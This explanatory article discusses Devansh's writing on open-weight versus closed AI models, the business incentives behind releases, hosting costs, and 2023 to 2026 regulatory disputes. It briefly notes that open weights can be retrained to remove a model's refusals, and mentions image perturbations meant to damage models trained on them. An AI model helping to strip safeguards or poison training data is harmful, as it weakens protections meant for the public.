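# Devansh on open-source AI, open weights and concentration of AI power

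## Who Devansh is and what the dispute over open models is about

Devansh is a researcher, consultant and writer on artificial intelligence (AI) who works in New York and publishes the newsletter *Artificial Intelligence Made Simple*. The newsletter explains technical work, such as a Microsoft model for climate forecasting, and comments on the business and politics around it. This coverage includes investigations of child labour in the technology industry and of who profits from climate change. The newsletter also covers a dispute that split the large AI companies in 2023 over whether to let anyone download the models they had trained. The companies opposed to this kept their models on their own servers and argued that publishing the most powerful ones would be dangerous. Devansh wrote about the financial incentives on both sides that December and returned to the economics of open source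 in October 2024.

Devansh comes to the question as someone who builds AI products. In early 2025 they told Karen, host of the interview series *AI, Software, and Wetware*, that they had covered AI research since about 2017, and that their first project was a system for detecting Parkinson's disease over phone calls, on old handsets and bad networks. At the time, they worked for SVAM, a software services group that operates in five countries, and were building document-review and citation tools with IQIDIS, a legal AI startup. By June 2026 they were Head of AI at IQIDIS, according to ACCESS Newswire's *Devansh Expands Open AI Research* (2026), a press release from Devansh's own organisation. According to the release, they research ways to make AI systems reason better through design instead of size, so that people without huge computing budgets can use them.

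By their own count, Devansh has a large readership, which *Why Companies Invest in Open-Source Tech and Research* put at about 200,000 readers a week in October 2024. A September 2025 press release, Mammoth Times' *Chocolate Milk Cult Spotlights AI Foresight*, gives more than a million a month, and the June 2026 release gives more than 1.5 million without specifying a period. The first two figures may well describe much the same audience, since one is weekly and the other monthly. None of the three comes from an outside audit. Devansh also runs a sister newsletter, *Technology Made Simple*, which lists over 29,000 subscribers.

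The October 2024 article opens by disclosing that Devansh consults for clients who want to build AI software, to check that their existing systems are efficient and secure, or to "identify the best opportunities for investments." Investors also read Devansh's work. The testimonials on Shoutout, a site that collects endorsements, include ones from a venture capitalist at Mundi Ventures and a partner at Seaya Ventures. A consultant who builds products on other companies' models gains when good models are cheap and free to modify, and one who advises on investments may have clients with money on either side. Devansh does not name those clients in the disclosure, or tell Karen whether IQIDIS relies on open or closed models. This is a reason to check Devansh's economic claims against other evidence, but not to dismiss them.

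Chocolate Milk Cult is Devansh's name for the community around the newsletter. The September 2025 release, which lists Devansh as its media contact, calls it "one of the biggest open-source AI research communities." This is the community's own description, and it uses "open-source" loosely. The release describes essays and discussion on Substack, LinkedIn and Medium, where readers are free to criticise and add ideas, but it mentions no model or program that the community publishes. Devansh similarly told Karen that their work has always been open source, in that anyone may share or translate it, and that this is why they have no paywalls. The newsletter directory Reletter, however, lists the pricing of *Artificial Intelligence Made Simple* as "freemium", which usually means free issues alongside a paid tier. "Open source" has a narrower meaning when applied to AI models, and much of the dispute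 concerns that meaning.

### Weights, open weights and open source

A model like the one behind ChatGPT is essentially a very long list of numbers. During training, a program feeds the model enormous amounts of text, compares the model's prediction of each next word with the word that follows, and adjusts the numbers slightly to make better predictions more likely. The final numbers are called the weights. When someone uses the model, a computer combines their text with these fixed weights in a long calculation.

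Anyone who has the weights file and the hardware to run it needs nothing more from the developer. They can also train the model further on their own data and change how it behaves, including its learned refusals to help with dangerous requests. In his executive order on AI, President Biden expected "substantial benefits to innovation" from widely available weights, and listed "the removal of safeguards within the model" among the security risks (quoted in O'Brien, 2023, *Meta and IBM face off against Google and Microsoft*).

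The developer of a closed model keeps the weights. Users send text to the developer's servers, or a partner's, and receive answers. The developer can raise the price, refuse customers, watch for misuse or withdraw the model. O'Brien points out that OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, built its systems this way in 2023 despite its name. A developer that publishes weights permanently gives up most of this control because it cannot recall the copies.

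DeepSeek-R1 is a well-known example of a published model. DeepSeek, a Chinese company, released it on 20 January 2025, and it performed comparably to o1, a closed OpenAI model, according to *Brief analysis of DeepSeek R1 and its implications for Generative AI* (2025). R1 is available under the MIT licence, which lets anyone use, alter and resell it. DeepSeek did not publish the training data, so the analysis classes R1 as open weights and "not truly open source."

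People who have permission to run a model may also lack the hardware to run it. Willison, in *34 posts tagged “deepseek”*, describes a 2026 DeepSeek release with 304 billion parameters (roughly, weights) that comes as a 167-gigabyte download. The file is already heavily compressed, at a little over half a byte per parameter, but it would still be too much for an ordinary laptop. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) reports that, on a widely used index of model ability, the best model that fits on a single server scores ten points below the top, and the best that fits on a single graphics processor scores 23 below. When Mozilla asked developers what held them back, the most common answer was the cost of infrastructure and computing, at 27%.

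The stricter term, open-source AI, comes from software, where it means that anyone may examine, modify and build on the code. The analogy with AI is awkward because weights are produced by training, and are closer to a finished program than to the source code that programmers write and can read. Someone who wants to know why a model turned out as it did needs the training code and some knowledge of the data. In 2024 the Open Source Initiative (OSI), the non-profit that keeps the standard definition for software, published a separate definition for AI that requires the weights, the code, and enough information about the data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

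Hardly any prominent release meets that standard. In August 2026 Mozilla examined 16 notable open releases and found that none includes the data recipe the OSI asks for. The ten criteria Mozilla prints beside its count come from the OSI's older software definition, which covers source code and licence terms (such as free redistribution and no discrimination against any field of use) but not training data. The data recipe requirement comes from the newer definition, and some people in the field consider even that one too lenient because it requires only information about the data, not the data itself. The count of zero holds for the best-known releases, which come mostly from companies, but a complete release is possible. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, cites a public consortium in Switzerland that trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights,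 the data and the training code.

For many users the missing recipe makes no difference. A firm that wants to run a model on its own machines to avoid a supplier's price rises needs only the weights and a permissive licence. But a researcher who wants to audit the model, or work out how to train a better one, needs the recipe too. James Landay of Stanford says in an article from Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, that "Open weights answer 'Can I run this?'", while full open source lets people ask whether they can trust the model and improve it. Open weights therefore weaken a developer's control over who may use a model much more than its control over the knowledge of how to make one.

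Devansh does not draw this distinction in any text whose wording is public. In the October 2024 article, "open source" means open-source software, a tool that a company builds at its own expense and then gives away. The subtitle of the December 2023 article describes Meta as fighting for "Open Source LLMs" (large language models, which produce text). Meta had published the weights of Llama 2, its main model at the time, but not the training data, so the phrase there most naturally means open weights. The industry and the press used it just as loosely. Devansh's "open source" is best read as a claim about models that people can download, unless the context points to software or to the free reuse of Devansh's own writing.

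### The two camps of December 2023

On 5 December 2023, Meta and IBM launched the AI Alliance, a group that promoted what it called an "open science" approach to AI. Dell, Sony and the chipmakers AMD and Intel joined, along with several universities and startups. O'Brien, who covered the launch for the Associated Press, contrasted the Alliance with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Those three had already formed their own industry group, the Frontier Model Forum, with Anthropic, another developer of closed models.

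Supporters of open models argued that openness helped science progress and kept power more widely distributed. Darío Gil, the head of research at IBM, said that the future of AI would rest on the open exchange of ideas. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused OpenAI, Google and Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying" for rules that would favour their own models and could concentrate power over the technology in their hands. Supporters of closed models argued mainly from safety. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, had told an interviewer at Stanford that April that some future system might be too dangerous to publish, such as an AI that had learned to set up its own biological laboratory. In the same interview, months before Devansh wrote about the dispute, Sutskever acknowledged that there were also "near-term and commercial incentives against open source." The two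 sides still disagreed about how much of the safety argument held up once those commercial incentives were taken into account.

The timing was probably deliberate, and at least convenient, because both camps had a text to influence that week. Biden's order, issued that October, had called for further study of open weights and given the Commerce Secretary until the following July to recommend a policy. In Brussels, negotiators were about to meet to finish the European Union's AI law and were still debating whether to exempt "free and open-source AI components" from some of its rules.

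The open and closed camps overlapped. When Meta released Llama 2 in July 2023, Fortune (2023) reported that the model would run on Microsoft's cloud service, and that Microsoft had also invested at least $10 billion in OpenAI. Microsoft could therefore earn money from both the leading open model and the leading closed one. Both camps also asked for regulation, though they disagreed about which kind.

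Devansh published *Unpacking the Financial Incentives for Open Source vs Closed Source* on 10 December, five days after the launch. In the subtitle, Meta is fighting for open models "while Microsoft wants to regulate them." This oversimplifies that week's dispute, since Microsoft had a part in Llama 2 and Meta did its own lobbying over the rules, but it shows that Devansh looked for an explanation in the two companies' finances.

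### What Devansh has written on the subject

Few of Devansh's texts deal with open models directly, and their full argument is public for even fewer.

| Text | Date | Available wording |
|---|---|---|
| *How to take back control of the internet* | 7 November 2023 | Title and subtitle |
| *Unpacking the Financial Incentives for Open Source vs Closed Source* | 10 December 2023 | Title and subtitle |
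| *Why Companies Invest in Open-Source Tech and Research* | 25 October 2024 | Free opening; the rest is for subscribers |
| Interview with Karen | Early 2025 | Full transcript |

The most important gap is the December 2023 article, which is closest to the subject. Its title and subtitle show what question Devansh asked and which companies they had in mind, but not their answer. The October 2024 article appeared in *The VC Corner*, another writer's newsletter. Its free opening makes the general claim that open and closed software depend on each other, but ends before the analysis of who gains from what. The November 2023 piece is about the internet at large, which according to its subtitle "sold out to corporate interest and governments." It is relevant here only because it suggests that Devansh was worried about concentrated power before the AI Alliance existed. The interview is the fullest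 source for their political outlook, including their doubts about regulation, though Devansh spends most of it on copyright, surveillance and the daily work of building AI tools.

The archive of *Technology Made Simple* lists *How Will Foundation Models Make Money in the Era of Open Source AI?* under February 2025, a few weeks after DeepSeek-R1 was released. The title alone is not evidence of what Devansh thinks, because the archive also includes reposts from other people's newsletters and *Artificial Intelligence Made Simple* has had at least two other authors.

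The dispute has changed a lot since these texts. Mozilla reports that by September 2026 the four highest-scoring models were closed and the next four were open, and that Chinese developers had built most of the widely used open models. It also reports that a major American lab had resumed publishing weights and that the US government had debated a ban on open models and decided against it. Devansh's views on DeepSeek-R1, the newer American releases and the proposed ban are unknown. All of these came after the 2023 and 2024 articles, and Devansh did not mention R1 to Karen.

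## Why companies release or withhold their models

Devansh filed the December 2023 article under "Markets". That autumn they had filed child labour and corporate control of the internet under "Investigations", so they seem to have approached the split between Meta and Microsoft more as a question of business strategy than of wrongdoing. It is unknown which incentives they had in mind for either company, and the free opening of the October 2024 article does not return to the split. That opening takes up a more general question and is the main source for Devansh's views on the economics of openness.

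### The October 2024 argument

A dinner with Eric Flaningam, an investor and writer, led Devansh to ask how a company gains from spending heavily on a tool and then giving it away, especially when this may expose trade secrets to competitors. They set out to answer the question "from a purely business perspective."

Their first premise is that open source suits large problems that affect many people. PyTorch, a free toolkit originally developed at Meta for building neural networks, is a good example. Almost every AI developer needs something like it, and few would win customers by writing their own.

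The second premise is that closed software refines the general solution for people with particular needs. A law firm, for example, wants a program that reads contracts rather than a toolkit for neural networks, and it will pay a company to build one.

Devansh argues that open and closed projects depend on each other. Without open source, closed companies would have to build everything from scratch, and Devansh writes that every closed project "would break" without open components. Open projects rely on money from closed companies, and without closed products the average person often would not have access to their results. Devansh therefore calls the opposition between open and closed a "false dichotomy" and describes the two as "often complementary forces."

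In Devansh's account, closed companies do useful work by paying for shared tools and turning them into something people can use, so this is not an argument against closed software as such. A caption in the same passage refers to Microsoft's open-source initiative, so Devansh evidently knew that the company they had portrayed as a would-be regulator in 2023 also gives software away. But the argument is about software and business strategy. It does not settle whether an AI company should keep its most powerful model to itself, and the open and closed sides can depend on each other while one of them holds most of the power.

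The argument also changes when the product is a model. Artzi points out in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that open-source software thrives on contributed labour, which requires only engineers' time. Training a model also takes a great deal of hardware and energy, which volunteers cannot contribute in the same way.

The mutual dependence Devansh describes is more one-sided for models than for software. Open models rely even more than open software on companies' money, or else on public money, as with the Swiss national model. Closed developers still need open tools and published research, but they do not need other people's weights, so OpenAI could go on selling ChatGPT even if every downloadable model disappeared.

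### How a company gains by giving a model away

Economists use the word "complementary" more narrowly. Two products are complements when a fall in the price of one raises demand for the other, as cheaper printers raise demand for ink. A company that sells ink may want printers to be nearly free, even if it has to make them itself. The same reasoning can apply to a company that makes money from something AI improves, such as advertising on a social network.

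The figures below are invented. Two companies have trained equally good models and must decide whether to publish the weights. They have already spent the training money, so it does not affect the choice.

- The advertising company makes $40 billion a year from ads and spends $4 billion running AI inside its own products. It could also earn $200 million a year by selling access to the model.
- The access seller makes $2 billion a year from customers who pay to use its model, and spends $1 billion running it. It has no advertising business.

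Suppose after a release, outside developers find improvements that cut each company's running costs by 5%. Cheap AI also helps people make more posts and better ads, which raises advertising profit by 0.5%. But other firms host the free model and undercut its maker. The advertising company loses all its access profit, and the access seller keeps $600 million of its $2 billion.

| Yearly effect of publishing (invented figures, $ million) | Advertising company | Access seller |
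|---|---|---|
| Lost profit from selling access | −200 | −1,400 |
| Lower running costs | +200 | +50 |
| Extra advertising profit | +200 | 0 |
| **Net effect** | **+200** | **−1,350** |

Both companies have the same model and want to make money, yet the advertising company should publish the weights and the other should not. Neither needs a view about openness to decide. The result depends on the numbers, though. If the advertising company could earn more than $400 million by selling access, it would also do better to keep the weights. If the improvements took a year to arrive, it would lose $200 million in the first year before gaining anything.

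The table also leaves out rivals. Another social network could download the model and use it to compete for the same advertisers. Meta seems to have thought of this in 2023, when it wrote a clause into the Llama 2 licence that required companies with more than 700 million monthly users to ask for permission. The limit affected Meta's largest competitors but almost no other developers. Fortune noted the irony of an "open" model with such a clause, and quoted the researcher Nathan Lambert, who observed that ChatGPT had only recently reached 100 million users.

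### Testing the account against evidence

Habibi, an economist at Bocconi University, compared major model releases with their scores on a widely used benchmark in *Open Sourcing GPTs* (2025). Developers were 10 to 11 percentage points less likely to open a model for every ten points (out of 100) by which it beat the best open one. For-profit organisations were 14–18% less likely to open their models than other developers, but among for-profits, the big technology companies were 20% more likely to do so than the rest, other things being equal. This is roughly what one would expect if companies with large businesses outside AI have more to gain from openness, and if developers lose more by giving away a better model.

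Habibi then built a mathematical model of the decision. In it, a company looks at the best free model and decides whether to train a better one. If it trains one, it can publish the new model permanently or keep it closed for another period and sell access. Selling access brings in money immediately. Publishing lets outsiders improve the technology, and the company benefits later when it uses the improved version in its own products.

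How much a company benefits from publishing its model depends on its share of the products that use it. A small company with few uses for the model gains little from faster progress and prefers immediate revenue. A company that owned nearly all the uses would also gain little, because outsiders' contributions would be trivial compared with its own resources. The companies most likely to publish are in between. Habibi includes the technology giants in this group, since language models have so many uses that even a giant owns only a modest share. As evidence, Habibi cites Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, who in 2023 wanted to build generative AI "into every single one of our products" and did not expect much revenue from Llama in the near term.

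Habibi's model also bears on the Microsoft half of Devansh's subtitle. In the model, a company far ahead of its open rivals can profit from making the open community less effective, because this slows those rivals down. Habibi relates this to calls from major technology companies for regulation of open releases. This is a coherent financial motive, and Devansh may well have had something similar in mind, but the model is not evidence of what Microsoft's executives wanted.

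DeepSeek is the main difficulty for this account. It is a specialist AI developer without anything like Meta's range of products, and Habibi's model suggests that such a company should sell access to its models. Instead, DeepSeek published R1 under a licence that lets competitors resell it. Habibi gathered much of the data a year before R1, in January 2024, when the best-known open models came from Meta.

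Mark Jamison and Byoungmin Yu of the University of Florida offer an explanation that could cover newer companies too. Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, used data from Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models, to estimate how developers choose among them. In simplified form, they give each model a score:

score = A × quality + β × openness + γ × (quality × openness) + α × cost per use + other features

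Openness ranges from just above 0 to 1 (fully open). The third term means openness can matter more or less in a better model. The higher a model's score relative to its rivals', the larger the share of developers who adopt it. The owner takes this into account when deciding how open to make the model.

Jamison and Yu estimate that the immediate benefits of openness cover less than half of its immediate costs. If a release cost its owner $100 million in lost sales and help to competitors, the immediate benefits would be worth less than $50 million. They attribute the rest of the benefit to knowledge that the owner gains from other developers' work. Developers who adapt an open model produce training examples, applications and evidence of what people use it for, which the owner uses to improve the next model. In open-source software, by contrast, contributors usually improve the current program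 directly.

That "less than half" estimate depends on the assumption that companies' choices about openness were profitable overall. The two economists did not observe the long-run payoff. They set the costs of openness so that their economic model reproduced those choices, then worked out how much future value would be needed to justify them. If a company published a model for prestige, to please a government or because its founder believed in openness, the calculation would count that motive as expected future profit. The estimate is therefore good evidence that quick returns do not explain open models, but weaker evidence that long-run profit does.

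The studies support Devansh's general point that a company can have sound business reasons to give technology away. They also suggest that those reasons depend on how good the model is and how long the company can wait. Devansh doesn't discuss either factor in the public part of the article.

### Meta's Muse models

Meta returned to open weights on 10 August 2026 with Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model. According to SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026), the model would normally need about 55 gigabytes of memory, but Meta's engineers reduced this to under 20, so it runs on a personal computer with one consumer graphics card. Meta promised the same day to publish the more powerful Muse Spark 1.2 within a few weeks, according to Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026).

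Meta published the weights a little over nine weeks later, on 15 October, under the name Muse Spark Open, and PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model. It has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active at a time. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) offers the weights and tools for retraining them but mentions no release of the training data, so the release is open-weights but not open source in the strict sense.

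Much of this fits the incentive account. In a July post quoted by Fortune (2026), Zuckerberg said Meta was focusing on strong models "at very low cost". Fortune was reporting on the earlier Muse Spark 1.1, which trailed the leading Anthropic and OpenAI models on a coding test. The word "US" in Meta's title also suggests that some foreign open models were at least as good. In Habibi's terms, Meta had little or no lead over the best free model and so gave up less by publishing. "Many developers" pay nothing under what Meta calls the licence's "limited commercial terms", but Meta evidently still expects the others to pay something.

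Meta's advertising business cannot fully explain when the company releases its models, because that business stayed the same while Meta published Llama 2, later held back its models, and then changed course again. Competition is a more likely cause. Nolan (2026) reported in *Meta launches new open-weight AI models* that Zuckerberg published a 6,500-word essay alongside Muse Glimmer and criticised American "restrictions" that benefit "foreign labs". Ars Technica read the essay as an attempt to set Meta apart from OpenAI and Anthropic. These are also business motives, which shows how easily an explanation based on incentives can fit any decision after the fact. Such an explanation would be more convincing if it had predicted when Meta would close its models and when it would open them again.

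Meta's own stated reason is that everyone should have access to the best models. Companies often describe such releases as "democratising" AI. *Why Companies "Democratise" Artificial Intelligence* (Osborne, 2024) set out to test that description by studying the commercial incentives behind 43 donations of AI software to the Linux Foundation, a non-profit. A commercial motive would not make Meta's stated reason false, but it would give users reason to ask whether Meta would keep releasing its models if the incentives changed.

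The release also makes Microsoft's position look less simple than Devansh's subtitle did. Contrary Research, which writes for investors, argues that Microsoft, Google and Amazon favour closed systems because control over models helps them sell computing through their cloud services. But all three offer Meta's new weights on those services. Any model, open or closed, needs computing, so a company that rents out servers can profit from both.

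### Why a free model can be expensive to run

Devansh has also written about running costs. In September 2025 they published *How to Reduce the costs of Running LLMs by 10-15x*, subtitled as a guide to "inference scaling" (inference is the work a computer does each time someone uses a trained model). The title does not show which methods Devansh recommends, what the 10-15x reduction is measured against or whether they had open models in mind. The research that ACCESS Newswire described also aims to reduce computing needs, but it is unknown whether Devansh thinks open models are cheaper than closed ones.

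Customers of a closed model pay the developer for each use. Jamison and Yu explain that customers using an open model pay for computing instead, whether they rent it from a cloud company or run the model on their own machines. They may also have to do the integration, debugging and maintenance that a closed provider would handle.

*When “Cheaper” LLM Hosting Gets Expensive*, by Patil at the insurer GEICO, found that the cost of a token (a word or piece of a word) could vary by as much as 36 times on the same graphics processor with the same model, depending on how busy the processor was. A rented processor costs the same each hour whether it is working or idle, so a company with little traffic spreads that cost over few tokens.

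The cost of running an open model depends on how fully a company uses its hardware. Suppose, using invented prices, that a processor rents for $4 an hour and can produce 20 million tokens in that time. A company that keeps it fully busy pays 20 cents per million tokens, while one with one thirty-sixth of the traffic pays $7.20. If a closed provider charges $2 per million, the open model costs the first company a tenth as much and the second more than three times as much, even though neither pays for the weights.

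Companies across the economy could save about $25 billion a year by using open models, the researcher Frank Nagle estimates in figures reported by MIT Sloan. The estimate leaves out the cost of switching, which varies widely between users because many have built their other systems around a closed model. Nagle expects switching to be expensive at first, though it may pay off eventually.

Small companies do not have to run the hardware themselves. Meta lists several firms that host Muse Spark Open, including Together AI, Fireworks and Baseten. A host can keep its processors busy by combining the traffic of many customers, which lowers the cost per token for all of them. The customer then depends on a supplier, but can move to another host of the same model if the price goes up.

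## Whether safety arguments protect the leading companies

Critics of the closed labs often describe safety as a pretext. In their view, the leading companies play up the dangers of AI so that governments will pass rules that smaller competitors cannot meet. The usual name for this is regulatory capture, in which firms shape the rules to serve themselves. The accusation combines three claims, and someone can accept one of them without the others:

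- Companies that ask for safety rules have a commercial motive.
- The rules would hurt developers of open models more than developers of closed ones.
- The dangers are too small or too uncertain to justify the rules.

Devansh has publicly made only the claim about motive, and only in outline. The title and subtitle of Devansh's December 2023 article link Microsoft's wish to regulate open models to financial incentives, but they don't show whether Devansh thinks the rules would be unfair or the dangers are not real.

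### Devansh on regulation and power

In the February 2025 interview, Devansh told Karen that they were "a little bit skeptical" of regulation because politicians make the rules, companies can lobby politicians, and AI companies have more lobbying power than their opponents. The two were discussing image generators that train on artists' work without permission, so Devansh was worried that companies would keep the rules weak. People who accuse AI companies of regulatory capture have almost the opposite worry, that the companies want strict rules because their rivals will struggle to meet them. Both worries depend on the idea that money shapes the law, and Devansh may well hold both, but expressed only the first to Karen.

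Devansh would rather people acted for themselves than rely on politicians and Silicon Valley, who they said are "not going to give you your power." They told Karen they were working with someone on "adversarial perturbation", which makes small changes to images that damage any model trained on them, so that companies have to obtain their data ethically. In the subtitle of *How to take back control of the internet* (November 2023), Devansh similarly promises to explain "how to start fighting back" against companies and governments. Someone with this outlook would probably distrust a government licensing board for AI, but the subtitle does not mention AI or licences.

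A month earlier, Devansh had published an article on the business of climate change. Its subtitle lists banks, oil companies, civil servants and "green solutions" (the quotation marks are in the original) among those putting profit first. Devansh was evidently willing to suspect a commercial motive behind a cause meant to protect people, at least on climate.

Devansh has written or said less about whether AI is dangerous. They told Karen that "things aren't as doom and gloom" as some people pretend, but they were talking about hype that frightens people into buying AI products. They also left AGI (artificial general intelligence, roughly AI with the full range of human abilities) off their December 2024 list of trends for 2025, and said so in the subtitle. Neither remark is about whether a downloadable model could help someone build a weapon. Devansh does take other dangers seriously, including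 surveillance, automated weapons and biased hiring tools.

### What a commercial motive proves

The claim about motive is easy to support, though its implications are less clear. Sutskever acknowledged the commercial incentives while he was still OpenAI's chief scientist, and in Habibi's economic model a company with a large lead can profit by slowing its open rivals.

When a company says that its private tests found a model too dangerous to publish, outsiders have to take its word, so its financial interest is a good reason to demand independent tests. That interest matters much less if the company publishes an experiment that others can repeat.

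Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in a June 2026 essay that the most powerful AI systems may come to resemble "weaponizable nuclear materials." The Washington Examiner's *Anthropic Armageddon*, an opinion article that quotes the essay, says in its headline that such fears "conveniently crush his competition." The fears may be correct even if they are convenient for him. Amodei's prediction is about what future models will be able to do, so testing it requires examining models as they improve.

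Supporters of open models, including Meta and Devansh, also have interests. Artzi argues that interests largely drive the debate and hide its complexities. Dismissing every argument from an interested party would leave few on either side.

### Why rules are harder on open developers

The claim about unequal burdens has a technical basis. Suppose people discover, a month after a model's release, that it gives useful help with making a pathogen. A closed developer can block those requests, close accounts or withdraw the model the same day, but an open developer can do nothing about copies on other people's machines. So a rule that requires developers to monitor misuse, or to be able to switch a model off, costs a closed developer some money and may be impossible for an open one to meet. Both can test a model before release, but the open developer has to show that it will be safe even after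 strangers have altered it.

Nobody can undo an open release, which is why some people fear it and also why rules are harder on open developers. An unequal burden is therefore weak evidence that someone designed a rule to protect the closed labs. A licence fee that only a large company could afford would be better evidence, because the fee would be unrelated to whether a model can be withdrawn.

The fact that a release of weights can't be undone matters less when similar weights are already public. An attacker who can download one dangerous model gains little from a second similar one, so withholding the second prevents little harm. The case for caution is strongest for the first open model with a given dangerous ability.

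*AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) is an early and detailed version of the argument that safety rules can centralise power. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, wrote it in response to *Frontier AI Regulation*, a white paper that proposed safety standards for the most capable models and discussed licences. Howard noted that many of the white paper's authors had connections to OpenAI and Google.

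Howard argues that nobody can guarantee that a general-purpose model will never cause harm, just as nobody can for a computer or a pen. A regulator who insists on a guarantee must keep the model itself from the public and allow only a narrow service such as ChatGPT. People inside the company can still retrain the full model, study its weights and use it to build the next one faster, so their lead grows. Licensing makes this worse because newcomers need permission to catch up, and the board that grants permission becomes a target for anyone who wants to control the technology. Determined groups would get the models anyway, either by stealing the weights or by training their own, which Howard estimated at the time would cost about $100 million.

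Howard would regulate uses of AI instead. People who cause harm would be liable for it, anyone connecting AI to sensitive infrastructure would have to disclose this, and some connections would need an audit. Governments would also secure dangerous equipment, such as laboratory machines that print DNA. This is a reasonable way to deal with a faulty medical system, because a court can identify and fine its owner. It works less well against someone planning a mass attack, who will not disclose anything and may not care about liability.

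Howard replies that most people are well-intentioned and could use equally powerful AI to protect themselves. Whether this works depends on the kind of attack. A software company can send out a patch within hours, but a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute.

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, objected in 2026 that a law exempting every open model cannot address catastrophic risks. An ability that is dangerous in a closed model is at least as dangerous in an open one, which nobody can withdraw. A developer whose model was likely to fail a safety test could also escape the law simply by publishing the weights. This is a strong objection to exempting all open models, but lawmakers could still exempt the less capable ones.

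### The charge against Anthropic

US officials have also raised the charge of regulatory capture. Vice President JD Vance suggested in Paris in February 2025 that AI companies asking for regulation might want to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. (Its author discloses that their fiancé works at Anthropic.) David Sacks, the White House's lead on AI and cryptocurrency, described a "doomer industrial complex" that pursued "regulatory capture" through fearmongering.

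In August 2026, Sacks said that Amodei wanted a "DMV for AI", a reference to the American offices that license drivers. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’*, objected that many industries thrive despite safety regulation. This is true, but it only partly answers Sacks, because an industry can thrive while its rules keep newcomers out. In November 2023, Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation* had made a more direct objection, pointing out that even challengers to the largest companies were asking the government to intervene.

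A post archived by the newsletter The Code appears to be Amodei's reply. It says the laws Anthropic backed exempt smaller developers. The threshold in SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI, is $500 million, and Anthropic had objected to a lower one in an earlier bill, SB 1047. Anthropic has also proposed stricter government tests for the most capable models than for the rest. If the industry agrees to slow down, Anthropic wants the limits to apply to the best models while others catch up. The post argues that these policies hurt the leading labs' business and help challengers, including developers of open models.

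If that description is accurate, it answers the simplest charge, that a market leader is asking for rules only it can afford to follow. But a size threshold protects startups and universities, not the strongest open developers. Meta, for example, would face the strictest tests and would also have to show that its weights would still be safe if altered. The threshold also creates a safety risk, since a small company could publish a very capable model.

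Anthropic's handling of its own product gives critics better evidence. Claude Fable 5, released in 2026, had filters against several kinds of risky request and against distillation, which means training one model on another's answers. The Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* explains that when a filter was triggered, an older model answered instead and the user was notified. For suspected distillation, however, Anthropic switched the model without telling the user. After researchers accused the company of hampering open-source work and centralising power, it apologised and changed the safeguard. Anthropic had been able to restrict its rivals without a regulator because it controlled the model they were using.

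### The 2026 debate over a ban

American officials and companies were also arguing about Chinese open models. When the Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3 in July 2026, Transformer's *Kimi K3 is no reason for China panic* called it a shame that no American company had an open equivalent. The possibility of a ban on open models had come up before K3, and in June an Interconnects opinion article, *Banning Open Source AI Would Be A Mistake*, argued that open source helps small companies challenge large ones, as the free operating system Linux did when it ended the dominance of Windows. The example fits AI less well because training models is expensive.

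An industry letter published by Microsoft (2026), which OpenAI later signed, defended open weights partly on safety grounds. The signatories argue that closed models are "not inherently safe", because outsiders can break into or misuse them, and they can fail without anyone outside the company noticing. When a few companies hold all the advanced models, each becomes a single point of failure. Open weights let many researchers look for weaknesses and develop safeguards.

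The signatories compare this with open-source software, where public scrutiny can improve security because maintainers fix the flaws people find and users install the new version. But if someone finds that a published model helps attackers, the attackers can keep using it even if the developer releases a safer version.

Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* (2026) reports that Amodei also disputed the letter's safety claims, denying that open weights necessarily make AI safer or give defenders an advantage over attackers. He agreed that they can improve access, competition and customers' control. Instead of a ban, he asked for tighter controls on chips going to authoritarian governments, action against large-scale distillation, and mandatory safety tests for sufficiently capable models, open or closed. The chip controls and the action on distillation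 would both hold back Anthropic's competitors, so the company has a commercial interest in them as well as a security argument.

Anthropic's July statement says the tests should determine whether open models carry extra risk. It also mentions new training methods that might make open weights safer, and says testing would have to be global and include China. Otherwise, a Chinese developer outside the scheme could publish a model that an American developer could not.

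The US government did not pursue a ban. Transformer described a rumoured alternative that would let American models, open or closed, reach the market faster if they were no more capable than the leading Chinese open models. The attraction is that such a release adds little danger when anyone can already download an equivalent model. But Chinese developers would then effectively set the American threshold. It would rise whenever they published a stronger model and stay the same if they stopped publishing their best ones, which Transformer expected them to do soon. The administration had also moved some way from Vance's position in Paris, and Anthropic welcomed the shift towards testing in its statement.

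Microsoft and OpenAI were both on the closed side in December 2023. A company can oppose a ban and still keep its best model closed, so their signatures do not put them in the open camp. But Devansh's description of Microsoft as the company that wants to regulate open models is no longer accurate. Even Anthropic opposed a ban, and the remaining disagreement was mostly about which models need testing and what the tests should show.

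No comment by Devansh on Kimi K3, the ban or the letter has been found. The press release that ACCESS Newswire carried a month earlier describes their community's "deliberate move away from closed infrastructure models", but the phrase refers to sharing research, not weights.

### Whether open weights disperse power

Mozilla estimates that the best open models are about four months behind the best closed ones. AIAIAI.FYI's *Open source* lists Hugging Face's estimate as two to five months, with open models costing a tenth as much. A million tokens of output cost $4.40 from GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model, and $50 from Claude Fable 5. A closed developer that raises its prices or turns a customer away therefore risks losing that customer to an open model that is nearly as good. A dangerous ability may also stay under a closed developer's control for only a few months, which gives everyone else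 little time to prepare.

Most customers have not switched to open models. Eastwood's *AI open models have benefits. So why aren't they more widely used?* reports that closed models account for about 80% of use and cost six times as much as open ones on average. Open models reach about 90% of closed models' performance when they come out and soon make up the difference. Closed developers evidently keep a great deal of market power even when a cheaper model is almost as good.

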